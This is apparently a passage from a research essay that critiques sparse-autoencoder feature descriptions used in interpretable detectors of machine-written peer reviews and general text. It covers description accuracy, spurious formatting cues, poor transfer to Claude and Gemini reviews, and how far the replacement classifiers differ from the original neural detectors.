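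The description about review feedback clearly fails, because all the human reviews are academic review feedback, yet the feature fires on only 229 of them. Its sample words are "acceptance", "reject" and "accepting", so it probably responds to certain ways of stating a verdict. The description still scored 0.87, presumably because the passages given to the scorer had those words marked. Even the description of the double colons seems slightly wrong, since its examples, such as "Quality:" in bold, have only one colon.

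Dugan and colleagues found such errors in an informal check. They had language models turn some of the descriptions into exact search patterns, then compared the matches with each feature's activations. About half of the descriptions were essentially perfect. The rest were too broad to varying degrees, covering text on which the feature doesn't fire. They explain that if a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the data never contain "Tom" anywhere else, both the description "Tom" and its score will look perfect. This limitation is in tension with the paper's conclusion that the descriptions have high precision as well as high recall.

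A correct description of one feature can also mislead a reader who doesn't see related features. In the detector for general text, a feature for the phrase "such as" adds 0.49 to the score on average, while a feature for "such as" introducing examples subtracts 1.23. A writer who sees only the first would conclude that the phrase looks machine-written, although the two together may well count toward "human".

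Two examples in the paper show how this affects a single verdict. The first is a machine-written interpretation of a newborn's blood test, which a classifier built on ordinary Gemma's features labels as machine text with a probability of 89%. One feature contributes 2.10 of the total score of 2.14, so without it the probability would be about 51%. That feature is described as being about phrases AI models use when declining personal questions, but it fires on words that include "Please note that". The second example is a human assessment of a machine-learning paper, correctly labelled as human. Part of the evidence for "human" comes from features described as being about medical professions, fictional characters and restaurant service. All of these descriptions had scores above 0.85.

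### Whether such traits are spurious

The instructions used to generate the machine reviews may explain some of these traits. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) told the language models to "thoroughly evaluate the paper", to support a given decision and to answer in JSON, a structured data format. The request for a thorough evaluation may have encouraged the word "thorough", and the request to support a decision may have encouraged explicit talk of acceptance and rejection. The JSON requirement may account for the square brackets, if Llama returned lists where the format called for plain text. These guesses are easy to test by generating new reviews with different instructions and counting how often the features fire.

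There is also evidence that the instructions don't fully explain the difference between the two kinds of review. Yu and colleagues told the models to cite related work and avoid generic comments, and the two best detectors in their tests, one of them their own, still separated the new reviews from human ones almost as well as before, or slightly better. They also had GPT-4.1 examine 500 machine reviews, and found that over 99% of those flagged by one detector made no reference to prior work. Several of the features that push toward "human" fit this finding. People who cite papers and tables write "et al.", "see" and "Figure", and often close a parenthesis just before a full stop. If the features are picking up these habits, the punctuation is a cue for a reviewer's specific references, and the detector is less superficial than the literal description suggests. Under either explanation, the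 detector could still mistake a careful human reviewer who cites nothing for a machine.

Other researchers had recommended removing all formatting features from such detectors. Dugan and colleagues reply that it is unclear which features should count as spurious. They see a good case for using a formatting quirk that appears consistently in machine text across contexts, and they want the company that runs a detector to decide feature by feature.

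This is a reasonable answer for a company that only wants accurate predictions, but it depends on the words "across contexts". When set to wrongly flag 5% of human reviews, the filtered classifier trained on Llama's reviews catches essentially all of Llama's, but only 43% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 30% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Many of its traits are evidently specific to Llama or the dataset rather than common to machine writing in general.

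The answer is less satisfactory for the person being judged. The feature for "thorough" fires on about 9% of the human reviews, so the word appears to be common in honest reviews too. The feature adds about 1 to the score on average, which multiplies the odds of a "machine" verdict by about 2.7. An auditor can see this and remove the feature, which is an advantage over an ordinary neural detector. But someone still has to decide what is fair to hold against a writer, and the description score doesn't help with that decision.

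### The replacement and the original

Dugan and colleagues replace a neural detector with a new classifier that uses readable concepts, although they describe their method as converting the detector. They train the new classifier on the correct labels, human or machine, and not on the neural detector's predictions, so nothing in the training rewards it for making the same decisions as the detector for the same reasons.

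In the reported results, the neural detector and the filtered classifier built from its features are both almost perfect on Llama's reviews. On Claude's reviews, the detector catches 96% and the classifier 43% when each may wrongly flag 5% of human reviews. They must therefore disagree on at least 53% of Claude's reviews. An auditor who compared them only on Llama's reviews would have wrongly concluded that the classifier closely reproduces the detector's decisions.

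The classifiers with the best results on new general text use features from a Gemma model that nobody had fine-tuned for detection, so they are even less like the neural detector. They may be better detectors, but they can't be used to explain how the neural detector decides.

If a university uses the replacement instead of the neural detector, the replacement's features and weights explain the verdicts that students receive. The explanation fails if the university keeps the more accurate neural detector and prints the replacement's reasons beside its verdicts. To justify doing that, researchers would have to show that the two detectors agree on the documents in question, including on their mistakes, and that changing the listed features inside the neural detector changes its verdict.

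Le Bail and colleagues come closer to explaining an existing classifier. They train an SAE together with a small classifier that learns to reproduce the original network's predictions, including its errors. They also remove features, run the original network's later layers on the altered reconstruction, and count how often the predicted class changes, both across all sentences and among those that activate the feature. The second count matters because a rare feature can determine the prediction in every sentence that activates it and still have a tiny average effect. But even a network that runs on reconstructions is a substitute for the original model, and *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) calls it a proxy.

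### What other feature-based classifiers checked

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, also used features of Gemma 2 2B to detect machine text, but they interpreted the features by reading examples and by amplifying features while the model wrote. They interpreted one strong feature as tracking excessive complexity and another as tracking assertive claims, while the public descriptions of the same two features are about mathematical expressions and diabetes. They consider the public descriptions too narrow, which is plausible because both features help to detect machine text on many subjects. But they give no scores for either set of descriptions, so a reader can't tell how well "excessive complexity" predicts when the feature fires. They also checked whether simple properties of the text could account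 for their features, and found that two features for particular families of language models were very sensitive to sentence length.

Gallifant and colleagues focused on accuracy and whether classifiers transfer between languages and models. For toxic text, classifiers trained on a language's own data consistently outperformed those trained on English. Such tests can show that a classifier depends on something specific to one language, but not whether a description of it is correct.

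Kerrigan and colleagues leave more of the checking to the user. Their tool shows which classes the network confuses among the articles that activate a feature, and lets users enter their own text to see whether the feature fires. If the description is "sports statistics", a user can try a table of election results or a match report without numbers. Dugan and colleagues' interface also highlights the words in a review that activate each feature, so a reviewer who doubts a description can compare it with those words.
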